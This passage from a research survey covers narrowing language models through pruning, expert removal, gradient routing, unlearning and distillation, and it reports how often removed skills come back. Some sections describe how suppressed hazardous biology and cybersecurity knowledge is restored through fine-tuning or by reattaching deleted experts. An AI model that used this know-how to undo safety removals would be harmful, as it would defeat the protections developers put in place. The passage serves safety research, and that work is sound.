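Most work on pruning for a particular domain aims to make a model cheaper to run, and treats the loss of other skills as a defect. *Compressing Language Models for Specialized Domains* (2025), for example, uses both general and domain text to choose which parts of the model to delete, so that the model does well in its domain "without sacrificing general capabilities".

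Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a similar aim in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*. Their method, Cus-Prun, defines an expert model by its language, domain and task, such as German, education and question answering. They assemble a set of documents for each of the three and measure how much removing a neuron changes a layer's output. They delete only the neurons whose removal changes the output little on all three sets.

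The table shows results for Llama-3-8B without retraining. Guessing would score 25 on MMLU. The specialist column averages three tests: school exams in several languages, medical questions and a task about product reviews. For the larger cuts, the researchers also removed whole layers.

| Share of the model deleted | MMLU | Specialist tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 59.7 |
| 25 per cent | 51.9 | 53.3 |
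| 35 per cent | 50.2 | 51.4 |
| 45 per cent | 48.4 | 50.6 |

With nearly half of it removed, the model kept about 85 per cent of its specialist score and 77 per cent of its MMLU score, though only 61 per cent of its original margin over guessing on MMLU. Mathematics scores fell more. In a separate set of models with a quarter of their parameters deleted, the average on GSM8K fell from 58.3 to 37.0. Cus-Prun also turned Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter general model, into a Chinese medical model. Its score on a Chinese medical exam fell slightly, from 50.6 to 48.7, and its average on general tests in English fell from 59.3 to 52.4. This is a good result for someone who wants a cheaper medical model, but the model can still do a very broad range of other tasks.

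The design of Cus-Prun helps explain why so much remains after pruning. The documents it uses for the language cover many domains and tasks, so a neuron that matters for German contract law also matters for the German documents. Cus-Prun therefore keeps that neuron even when the developer wants a German medical model. It deletes neurons that hardly anything uses, and deleting those can't narrow a model much.

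In the same comparison, a cruder method that deletes whole layers lowered the MMLU score to 7.9 at a similar size. As with the Taobao model, a score so far below chance probably reflects invalid answers as well as lost knowledge. Zhao and colleagues did not retrain their pruned models and leave open how well the models would respond to retraining.

Deleting weights can improve a model at one task while barely changing its other skills. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses training on a single task to choose a small number of weights to set to zero. This raised performance on that task by up to 53.2 points. In three Llama models, accuracy stayed within one point of the original on each of six other benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, common sense and programming.

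### What pruned models can still do

Pruning a multilingual model for one language is a natural test of narrowing, because researchers can ask the same questions in each language. In *Investigating Language-Specific Calibration for Pruning Multilingual Large Language Models*, Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2024) deleted half of the individual weights in several models, using sample text in one language, called calibration text, to judge which weights mattered. Calibrating in German usually best preserved the ability to predict German text, but it had little effect on which facts the models retained. The table gives scores out of 100 on factual questions for Llama-3-8B, pruned with a method called SparseGPT.

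| Version | Questions in German | Questions in English |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.8 | 38.3 |
| Pruned with German text | 10.5 | 19.8 |
| Pruned with English text | 9.7 | 20.2 |

When pruned for German, the model lost more than half of its score in German and kept about half of its score in English, almost the same as when it was pruned for English. Kurz and colleagues conclude that pruning mainly damages features that languages share, including those involved in knowledge and reasoning. Narrowing should do the opposite, because the retained domain needs those features too.

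A pruned model can come close to giving correct answers even when it seems to have lost a skill. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used English calibration text to prune half of the weights in Qwen3-8B, then asked the model questions about short passages in nine languages. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. The original model had answered some of the Swahili questions correctly both in its own words and as multiple choice. For 39 per cent of these, the pruned model still chose the correct option but failed to write the answer itself. In such cases across the nine languages, the first token of the correct answer typically ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions, out of about 152,000 possible tokens.

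The pruned model recovered many of these answers when given a worked example or several attempts. One worked example in the prompt narrowed the gap between the original and pruned models in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5. Across all nine languages, pruning lowered accuracy on single answers from 46.9 to 37.8 per cent, but the share of questions with at least one correct answer in ten attempts fell only from 57.0 to 56.3 per cent.

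Wen and colleagues describe the answers as "demoted, not erased". However, each prompt included the passage containing the answer, so the models kept the ability to find an answer in a Swahili text, but not necessarily the knowledge stored in their weights. Losses were more severe in Bengali and Telugu, where extra attempts recovered few of the missed answers, and in the smaller Qwen3 models, which also lost the ability to pick the right option.

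Repeated attempts also matter in programming. In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, Song and Zheng (2026) tested a pruned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 14 problems that the original had solved on every attempt. After they deleted 30 per cent of the width of its feed-forward layers, where most of its neurons are, it succeeded on about 30 per cent of attempts but still solved every problem at least once. Testing it only once per problem would have led to a large underestimate of its ability. When they deleted half of the width, the model kept on average only 48 per cent of the original's range of solvable problems, even with hundreds or thousands of attempts at each one. It kept far more when they deleted whole experts instead.

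These tests involved no retraining, but someone with the weights could try that too. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, measured the effect of retraining on four small general models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They first deleted between an eighth and a quarter of the layers, which cut both tool calling and school mathematics to at most 7 per cent of their original scores. They then retrained the models on a million tokens, split equally among six kinds of material, so only about 170,000 tokens were for tool calling. Tool calling recovered to between 54 and 97 per cent of its original level.

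Mathematical ability recovered much more slowly, reaching 15 to 38 per cent of its original level after a million tokens of retraining and 29 to 58 per cent after 4.5 million. The researchers were compressing these models, not narrowing them, and their retraining data closely resembled the tests, so the skills may have recovered less fully in other settings. They also had no control model. Still, a million tokens is tiny compared with pretraining, so most of the tool-calling skill must have survived the loss of the layers.

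Short relearning tests underestimated how far mathematics would recover in two of the models. Dhoka and colleagues first ran trials of up to 300,000 tokens and fitted curves to predict how far each skill would recover. For these two models, the curves predicted that mathematics would level off after regaining at most a tenth of its original score. With longer training, the models reached 29 and 34 per cent and were still improving. The researchers conclude that short trials cannot distinguish a skill that is recovering slowly from one that has stopped recovering. A company that pruned its medical assistant and tested it with a similarly small amount of retraining on code could easily mistake a slow recovery for removal.

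## Removing experts from mixture-of-experts models

Removing one skill from an ordinary network without damaging others is hard because the same neurons contribute to several skills, but a mixture-of-experts model is already divided into experts. If some experts handled only programming, a developer could delete them from a medical assistant, removing both the skill and the weights that held it.

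### How a router chooses experts

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 256 experts in most of its layers. When a token reaches one of these layers, it carries an internal state *h*, which is a long list of numbers. The router scores every expert for that token, and the layer runs only the eight with the highest scores. It then adds their outputs to the token's state:

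new *h* = *h* + Σ gᵢ × Eᵢ(*h*)

Here Eᵢ(*h*) is the output of expert *i*, and gᵢ is the weight the router assigns to it, which is zero for every expert the router didn't select. Each of these layers also has a shared expert that processes every token, which the formula omits.

Deleting an expert means removing its weights and its entry in the router, which then chooses among the remaining experts. This is mechanically simple, but whether it separates one skill from another depends on what each expert has learned, and ordinary training doesn't make the router sort tokens by subject. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) grouped tokens by which experts processed them in a standard model and got groups such as proper names, definite articles and prepositions, which are common in both drug leaflets and contracts.

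### Finding a domain's experts with 25 examples

The experts in DeepSeek-R1 seem to specialize more by subject. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, ranked the model's experts by the total weight the router gave them on mathematics, science and programming problems. The top 16 experts in each layer were mostly different for the three subjects. The top 128 overlapped more, and so did the experts in the early layers, which probably do more general work.

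Their pruning method, EASY-EP, starts with 25 sample problems from one domain. The full model answers them, and a program runs the problems and answers through the model once more to score each expert:

score of expert *i* = Σ over tokens of gᵢ × ‖Eᵢ(*h*)‖ × (1 − cos(*h*, new *h*))

The first factor is the weight the router gives the expert. The second is the size of the expert's output, because an expert with a large weight may still contribute almost nothing. The third is how much the experts together change the direction of the token's state. If the direction hardly changes, the token adds little to the score, since other experts would have produced much the same state. The developer keeps the highest-scoring experts in each layer and deletes the rest, without retraining.

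A few examples are enough because the ranking of experts stabilises quickly. When Dong and colleagues ranked experts by router weight alone, they identified over 90 per cent of the important experts from five programming problems and 99 per cent from 25.

They pruned the model separately for each domain and tested each pruned version in its own domain. The average covers eight tests, including two more mathematics tests that are not in the table.

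| Test | All 256 experts | 128 experts | 64 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics competition) | 77.1 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.3 | 61.1 | 42.5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 70.9 | 70.1 | 67.5 |
| USMLE (medical licensing questions) | 92.7 | 91.7 | 26.6 |
| FinanceIQ (finance exams) | 82.1 | 78.8 | 33.9 |
| AgentBench-OS (operating a computer) | 40.5 | 37.9 | 27.3 |
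| Average of eight tests | 67.20 | 66.55 | 45.22 |

The model performed almost as well after half of its experts were removed. When 128 experts were chosen at random, it averaged 17.44, so performance depends heavily on which experts are chosen.

At 64 experts, R1's mathematics and science scores held up, but its medical score fell to roughly the level of guessing. DeepSeek-V3-0324, which has the same architecture but doesn't write R1's long chains of reasoning, fell only from 87.5 to 84.6 on the medical questions after the same cut, so R1's drop probably doesn't mean that medicine needs more experts. Dong and colleagues suspect that heavy pruning damages R1's ability to write long answers and may leave its domain knowledge intact.

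Later selection methods do slightly better. In *OMP-MoE* (2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 89.8 per cent on GM8K's school maths problems with half of its experts removed, compared with 89.1 for the full model. But according to *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), models pruned for biomedicine can become less reliable about facts before their test scores drop.

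### What a model pruned for mathematics can still do

Dong and colleagues pruned experts to save memory, but they also tested some of the pruned models outside the domains they were pruned for. Each row below is a version of DeepSeek-R1, and the pruned versions have 128 experts per layer.

| Pruned for | AIME 2024 | Programming | Science | Operating a computer | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
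| (full model) | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 40.5 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
| Mathematics | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 3.5 | 46.4 | 58.2 |
| Programming | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 16.0 | 41.8 | 53.0 |
| Science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 4.2 | 75.9 | 57.5 |

The mathematics version kept nearly three-quarters of its original programming score. At 46.1, it programmed almost as well as the complete DeepSeek-V3-0324, which scored 48.5, so a company selling it could not claim that it is unable to write software. Only the ability to operate a computer nearly disappeared. The models had no worked examples or retraining, so these scores are the minimum they can achieve.

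Dong and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, with similar results. They deleted the experts that were among the top 128 for mathematics but not for science or programming. The AIME score fell by only about an eighth, from 77.08 to 67.33, and the other two subjects barely changed. When they instead used EASY-EP's own score to pick the experts, AIME fell only to 72.67, while science and programming fell more, from 70.91 to 59.09 and from 63.32 to 55.68.

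The rest of the skill could be in experts that several subjects use or in parts of the model outside the experts. Other experts may also have taken over from the deleted ones. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. There is good evidence, though, that mixture-of-experts models have a lot of spare capacity. When Dong and colleagues chose one set of 128 experts for all their domains at once, the model still averaged 61.47, or 91 per cent of the full model's score. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS could lose about half of its experts without getting worse, and that the pattern was much the same in every subject. That study chose experts with general text, which favours experts that many subjects use, so it may understate specialisation. But if half of the experts can do nearly everything,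 removing the other half need not remove any particular ability.

A whole expert may also be the wrong unit to remove. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) attributes specialisation to individual neurons, within and across experts. In that study, six models kept 90 to 98 per cent of their performance when each used only three-quarters of its expert neurons, a single set chosen for all domains together.

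The most direct attempt to make a pure specialist failed. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, scored each expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by its importance for programming divided by its importance for general conversation, then kept the half with the highest ratios. The resulting model solved 20 per cent of the problems in HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises, compared with 89 per cent for the original model and 31 per cent for one that kept a random half of the experts. The ratio discards experts that are active on every kind of text, and the model needs them to write code. When Jha kept the experts that contributed most on a mix of 70 per cent coding and 30 per cent general text, the model solved 90 per cent of HumanEval+, but its score on a second set of exercises fell from 77 to 73 per cent.

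A few experts are essential whatever the subject, so a specialized model has to keep them. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) describes deleting three particular experts from the early layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has thousands. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (the number e raised to the power of the loss) rose to 59.86. Deleting three experts from the last layer instead left it at 8.71.

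### What remains outside the experts

Expert pruning keeps the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, and the embeddings, which turn each token into numbers. It usually keeps the shared experts too, as EASY-EP does. Based on the sizes Jha reports, these parts hold only about 3 billion of Qwen3.6's 35 billion parameters, but they process every token, whatever the subject.

Retraining other parts of the model can restore some of the ability lost when experts are removed. Jha pruned the model to a quarter of its experts, which raised its perplexity on general conversation from 5.2 to 30.9. Jha then trained it on 1,863 exchanges drawn from the same mix of coding and general prompts, with answers written by the original model. The remaining experts stayed frozen. Only the router was trained, along with small add-ons to the attention layers and the shared expert. In under three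 hours on one small machine, general perplexity fell to 9.4, which reversed two-thirds of the increase in loss caused by pruning. The model's score on the HumanEval+ programming benchmark also rose, from 79 to 84 per cent.

Jha measured this only by perplexity, so it is hard to say how much conversational skill it represents. Perplexity can be misleading. In the same study, the model with a random half of its experts had a better perplexity on code than the original, but it scored 58 points lower on the exercises. A more useful test would be to retrain DeepSeek-R1's mathematics version on a little code and compare it with a control model, but nobody has done this.

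### Training experts to specialise by subject

If ordinary training doesn't sort experts by subject, a developer could change the training. Wang, Bhagia and Min, of the University of California, Berkeley and the Allen Institute for AI, did this with a rule that needs no subject labels. The rule relies only on the fact that the tokens in one document are usually about the same subject.

For each training document, the program averages the router's probabilities over all the tokens and takes the *d* experts with the highest averages. The router must then pick each token's eight experts from this pool. Documents on similar subjects tend to get similar pools, while a medical article and a film review might get different ones. The program draws *d* at random for each document, from 8 up to all 127 experts that the router controls, so that the finished model works with subsets of any size.

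Developers usually add a training penalty that spreads tokens evenly over the experts. When the penalty is applied to a handful of documents at a time, it pushes tokens from the same document toward different experts, which makes it harder to keep each document to one pool of experts. Wang and colleagues measured evenness over many documents at once, so different documents could use different experts while each one kept to its pool.

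The researchers trained a model with 14 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, and a standard model with the same architecture for comparison. In the new model, the groups of tokens that shared experts corresponded to subjects such as health, US politics and film reviews. With all their experts, the two models performed about equally well. The researchers then kept only the best experts for each subject area of MMLU, a broad knowledge test. With a quarter of the experts, the new model's score fell by about 1 point and the standard model's by about 10. With an eighth, the new model's score fell by about 3 points and the standard model's by about 15.

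Both models were weak, scoring about 43 on a test where guessing earns 25, so a 10-point loss was more than half of the standard model's margin over guessing. The rule worked best when used from the start of pretraining. When Wang and colleagues instead applied it to a finished standard model for another 50 billion tokens, keeping only a quarter of the experts lowered the score by 3.5 points, a smaller loss than in an unmodified model but a larger one than in a model trained with the rule throughout.

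This is the most promising design so far for a developer who wants to extract a specialist model, but Wang and colleagues never tested a subset of experts outside its subject, so we don't know whether the health subset can still answer questions about law. The nearest evidence comes from MMLU's "other" category, a mixture of leftover subjects, where small subsets did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. This suggests that subsets lack breadth. But they may keep some ability outside their subject, because the early layers showed little division by subject and every subset includes the shared expert and the attention layers. Wang and colleagues propose that operators could switch off the experts for gambling or adult content, or restrict those for biomedicine, but they haven't tried it.

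### Steering knowledge into parts that can go

The pools form by themselves, so a developer can't be sure that everything about a subject ends up in one place. Gradient routing gives the developer more control. In ordinary training, each example changes every weight that contributed to the error. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced masks that let chosen examples change only chosen weights. If text about biology changes only one region of the network, deleting that region after training should remove what the model learned about biology.

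*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tested a stricter version, selective gradient masking, on a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, the researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. Training on articles labeled as biology changed only these reserved parts. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved parts off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. They trained on the remaining articles normally. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

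To test relearning, they then trained each model on text that was half biology and counted the biology tokens it needed to match an ordinary model's loss on biology.

| How the model lost biology | Recovery cost (biology tokens) |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after ordinary training | 13 million |
| Leaving biology articles out of training | 85 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |

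The two models with articles left out serve as controls. Compared with them, selective gradient masking removed biology knowledge rather than just suppressing it, which is the best result for any method that includes the unwanted text in training. Wikipedia's biology articles total only about 137 million tokens, so relearning took about two-thirds as much biology text as the original training included.

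Some of the difference may have arisen because the masked model was slightly worse at everything, as if it had received about 5 per cent less training, and a weaker model relearns more slowly. When Shilov and colleagues adjusted for this, the later part of its relearning looked like that of the model that had missed only the biology articles. The model was also tiny, and the researchers measured loss, not whether it could answer questions about biology.

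Gradient routing works well even when some labels are missing. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parts, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on one million tokens of it. Once the reserved parts have learned some Spanish from labelled text, training on unlabelled Spanish mostly changes those parts too.

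In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module per subject to each layer, next to a large core that is always on. They trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. After a single training run, the developer can serve one customer with the virology module and another without it.

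The GRAM paper reports a compute ratio, which is the share of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same loss. In a small test on children's stories, where the modules held story topics, deleting modules lowered the ratio on those topics to 0.77. The ratio stayed this high because stories on different topics share most of their language. Brief fine-tuning on the missing topics raised it to 0.86, compared with 0.87 for models that had never seen those topics and 0.98 for models put through unlearning. Larger models trained on the real subjects showed a wider gap between the retained and removed subjects. When half of the text was unlabelled, the ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, which let the unlabelled text through.

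The relearning test on the real subjects used only about half a million tokens per subject, and Roland and colleagues expect more training to restore more of what the model lost. They also haven't tested the effect of fine-tuning such a model into an assistant.

The larger difficulty for narrowing is that gradient routing removes only the subjects the developer labelled before training. Everything else goes into the core. Roland and colleagues used 20 modules in the story experiment, but a medical assistant would need one for every subject it should lose. Where two skills overlap, as medicine and programming do, the shared part has to stay in the core. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible with any method in such cases.

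### Moving knowledge inside a finished model

Gradient routing normally requires training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to existing mixture-of-experts models. Its method, REX, adds eight experts to each layer, copied from the experts that the router uses much more for hazardous text than for general text. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, general text updates only the old ones, and an added penalty pushes the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts. The developer then deletes the new experts.

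The deletion left most of the knowledge in the model. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score fell from 83.2 to 62.9. Jin and colleagues say the rest of the knowledge is partly in the original experts and partly in the attention layers and shared experts, which the method doesn't change. They had to follow the deletion with ordinary unlearning, which lowered the score to 32.4.

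They then fine-tuned several versions on 250 million tokens of general instructions, with the life sciences taken out.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | Biology score before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 84.0 |
| Unlearning only | 41.6 | 78.8 |
| Experts deleted, then unlearning | 32.4 | 63.0 |
| The same, with the deleted experts put back during fine-tuning | 32.4 | 42.8 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the last figure, 42.8. To get it, the developer has to reattach the hazardous experts, fine-tune the whole model and delete them again, so that they absorb any biology knowledge that returns. This suits a developer preparing a model for release, but someone who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts, so the figure for them is 63.0. That is still better than unlearning alone, but training on unrelated text restored more than half of the lost score. Training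 on biology would presumably restore more.

The deletion also lowered scores in neighbouring subjects. Biology and health questions make up 15 per cent of MMLU but accounted for over half of the points lost on it. Intern-S2, another of the models, scored 68.2 on these subjects after the full procedure, compared with 85.8 after unlearning alone. A medical assistant made safer with REX would therefore lose some of its medical knowledge.

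### Deletion binds only the copy that was cut

DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and the Allen Institute have published the full weights of the models in these experiments. Anyone who wants the removed skills can download the original model instead of retraining the pruned one.

Anyone with the original model could also repair the narrowed copy, because Jha's procedure leaves the surviving experts byte-for-byte identical to the originals, so the missing ones would fit back into place. When Jin and colleagues reattached the hazardous experts to the cleaned version of Qwen3.5, the biology score rose from 32.4 to 80.8 without any training. A company that narrows a public model into a medical assistant therefore can't promise that restoring the deleted abilities would take more than downloading the original. It could promise that only while the full model and the deleted experts stayed private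 and nobody had stolen them.

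## Distilling a narrowed model into a new one

Expert pruning doesn't change the weights it keeps, so they may still encode knowledge of the unwanted subject. Distillation can avoid this, because a student that starts from random weights learns only from the teacher's outputs. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a student learns only the skills its teacher shows, or also those that unlearning has hidden without removing.

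### Same outputs, different weights

Lee and colleagues trained small language models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in each one's training data. One model, with 100 million parameters, learned English and Korean from about two billion tokens, and the researchers aimed to remove its Korean while keeping its English. Another, with 300 million parameters, learned arithmetic from equations and short word problems, along with ordinary English text. There they aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. For each case, they trained a control model, which they call an oracle, on data without the unwanted material.

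They then trained the model that knew both languages to reproduce the oracle's predictions on English and Korean text until the two models' outputs were nearly identical. They trained a randomly initialised network the same way. Finally, they trained each model on Korean for 500 steps, or about eight million tokens, using ten different learning rates, and recorded the best result an attacker could have had at each point.

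The model that could once use Korean relearned it much faster than the oracle did, while the randomly initialised student relearned it about as slowly as the oracle. The arithmetic models showed the same pattern. The best behavioural result an unlearning method can achieve is to match a model that never had the skill. The model that could once use Korean achieved this almost perfectly, but its skill was only suppressed.

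This is possible because many different sets of weights produce the same outputs. Consider a toy network with 100 inputs:

y = g × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀)

Suppose the hundred *w*'s encode a skill and *g* controls whether the result gets through. If *g* is zero, the output is always zero, whether the *w*'s hold the skill or random numbers, so no test of the outputs can distinguish the two networks. But an attacker can restore the network that holds the skill by changing *g* alone, and has to train all hundred *w*'s in the one that holds random numbers. Real networks have no single switch like this, but Lee gives a similar explanation for them in a later essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Lee writes that fine-tuning restores a suppressed behaviour in the easiest way, by reconnecting it to structure that is still there.

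*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that recovery speed can vary even between models that hold the same information. It constructs cases in which a model holds no information about the unwanted data but recovers in one training step. Although these examples are artificial, they mean that a company can't calculate how difficult recovery would be from its model's contents alone, and must also make assumptions about the attack.

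Distillation doesn't help much if the student keeps the old weights. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) instructs a model to respond as if it had never known the Harry Potter books, then trains the same model to give similar responses without the instruction. Deleting the instruction no longer restores the knowledge. But the student starts with its original weights, so the experiment with the oracle suggests that a little fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back.

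### Three ways to suppress a skill

In practice a developer has no oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues made their teachers with three existing unlearning methods.

Gradient difference is the common form of unlearning, which pushes the loss on the text to forget ever higher:

L = L_keep − λ × L_forget

In the language experiment, the loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to 35.1. Guessing evenly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of only 12.5, so the model had become confidently wrong about Korean. Its loss on English rose slightly, from 4.94 to 5.08.

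Maximum entropy uses the same uniform target as Exclusive Unlearning, but applies it only to the text to be forgotten. Here the loss on Korean settled at 12.4, almost exactly the loss of a uniform guess, and the loss on English reached 4.99. In the arithmetic model, accuracy on multiplication and division fell from 87 to 1 per cent, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88 to 80 per cent.

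RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, changes the model's internal states instead of its predictions. It minimises

L = ‖*h*(forget text) − c × u‖² + α × ‖*h*(keep text) − *h*₀(keep text)‖²

where *h* is the internal state at a chosen layer, *h*₀ is the same state in the original model, u is a fixed random direction and c sets its length. The first term pushes every state for unwanted text towards the same meaningless point, and the second holds the other states in place. It worked poorly in the small language model. Even at the lowest learning rate, the loss on English rose to 5.46 while the loss on Korean reached only 7.27.

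RMU is commonly used on larger models, but they also relearn what it suppressed. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a version of Llama-3.1-8B treated with RMU regained about 27 percentage points on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity after modest retraining. Some other methods seemed to resist relearning only because they had wrecked the model's general abilities. A relearning test should therefore be accompanied by a test of the domain the model is meant to retain.

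### Starting again from random weights

Lee and colleagues call their basic method Unlearn-and-Distill. The unlearned model serves as the teacher, and a randomly initialised student of the same size learns to reproduce its predictions on the original pretraining text, including the Korean. The teacher's predictions are still useful on English text. On Korean text, a teacher unlearned with the maximum entropy method assigns roughly equal probability to every token, and the student learns to do the same.

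The students resisted relearning better than their teachers, and some were nearly as resistant as the oracle. However, distillation can't do much to make up for poor unlearning. *Distillation robustifies unlearning*, a LessWrong post about the paper, explains that RMU suppressed multiplication and division poorly, and the student distilled from the RMU model relearned them quickly.

When the teacher's skill had been thoroughly suppressed, distillation came close to removing it. But these skills were easy to teach even to a model that had never had them. The researchers mention in the discussion under the post that an attack using about two million tokens brought the arithmetic oracle to 50 per cent on the operations left out of its original training. The models were also very weak. The language model's loss of 4.94 on English means that its predictions were about as uncertain as an even choice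 among 140 tokens.

### A dial between cost and robustness

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). The developer first suppresses the unwanted skill with an ordinary unlearning method and makes a copy of the result. The next step damages every weight in the copy:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × N

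N is a random number of the kind used to initialise a new network, α sets how much of the old weight to replace, and β sets the size of the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.20 plus a small random amount. The developer then distils the undamaged model into the damaged copy. Training stops when the copy reaches 95 per cent of the undamaged model's performance on the retained domain, or after one pass through the pretraining data.

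At α = 0 the student is simply the unlearned model. With both α and β at 1, nothing remains of the old weights, and UNDO becomes Unlearn-and-Distill. Lee and colleagues measured the settings in between with

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

where each P is a model's performance on the unwanted skill after relearning. A score of 0 means that the model is no more resistant than the unlearned one, and 1 means that it matches a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

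Raising α made the models more robust but made distillation take longer. In the language model, robustness and distillation time rose together roughly linearly, and an α of 0.2 already slowed relearning noticeably. The arithmetic model needed an α of about 0.55. Changing β made much less difference, which suggests shrinking the old weights matters more than adding noise. UNDO resisted relearning better than several other methods designed for that purpose, which lost much of their effect when the attack lasted 500 steps.

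The paper's main claim is that UNDO, at its strongest setting, matches the robustness of perfect filtering while using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation and needing labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. The computation figure is relative to training a filtered model from scratch and leaves out the computation used to train the original model. It may not hold for larger models. A commenter on the post had expected full distillation to take about a tenth of the computation of pretraining, but in these experiments it took about as much as training a filtered model. One of the researchers was also surprised, and suspected that the original models had been pretrained too little.

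The commenter also calculated that 50 per cent robustness took about 30 per cent of the computation needed to train from scratch, and called this "brutally expensive". The researchers replied that the percentages were useful mainly for comparing noise levels, and that AI companies probably have faster ways to distil. In Michaud and colleagues' work, pruned models needed less data than distilled models of the same size.

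The saving in labels is also debatable, because a developer could label the same small sample, train a classifier on it and use the classifier to filter the rest of the data. The researchers' best answer is that a developer can check and adjust unlearning before the compute-heavy distillation step, whereas they can tell how well a filter worked only after pretraining a new model.

### Hazardous knowledge in a larger model

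Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters. They used the biology and cybersecurity parts of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. They suppressed this knowledge with maximum entropy or RMU, then applied UNDO with α at 0.25 and β at 0. With these settings, they multiplied every weight by 0.75 and added no noise before distillation.

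UNDO made the models more resistant to relearning in both subjects and with both unlearning methods, even against the strongest attack the researchers tried. But it also lowered the average MMLU score by 4.9 points, so its overall trade-off was about the same as that of the other methods, without the clear lead it had in the toy experiments.

Stronger damage should have given more robustness, but the model couldn't recover from it. At the highest α, it scored no better than guessing.

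| α | MMLU score after distillation (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55 |
| 0.25 | 49 |
| 0.35 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 25 |

Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015 per cent of the two trillion Google used to pretrain Gemma. At an α of 0.6, the toy models had needed about 35 per cent of their pretraining data for language and 20 per cent for arithmetic. At 35 per cent, Gemma would need 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many as they used. A large AI company could afford that. Their explanation is plausible, but the Gemma experiment doesn't test it.

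### Related methods at a billion parameters

Two papers from November 2026 test related ideas in models with about a billion parameters. In *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, Luong and Chen (2026) also shrink a model and repair it, but they move its weights part of the way back to their values before fine-tuning instead of towards zero. They tested this on models, including Llama-3.2-1B, that had been fine-tuned on facts about fictional authors. After shrinking a model, they briefly retrained it on the facts to keep. They used the resulting change in its predictions to make a rough estimate of what a model that had never seen the unwanted facts would predict, then distilled this estimate into the model.

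On several measures of forgetting, the resulting model was on average 3.7 times closer than the next-best method's model to one that had never seen the unwanted facts, and it stayed close under relearning attacks. But the method needs a copy of the model saved before it learned the unwanted material. A company narrowing a foundation model usually has no such copy, because the model learned medicine and programming together.

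The LessWrong commenter had suggested another approach, applying unlearning during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this in *DETER*, with medicine as the unwanted subject. They left medical documents out of the training text, and after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that raised the loss on some of the excluded documents. To measure how hard it was to restore the medical knowledge, they counted how many tokens of medical research text each model needed to match the loss of a model trained on everything.

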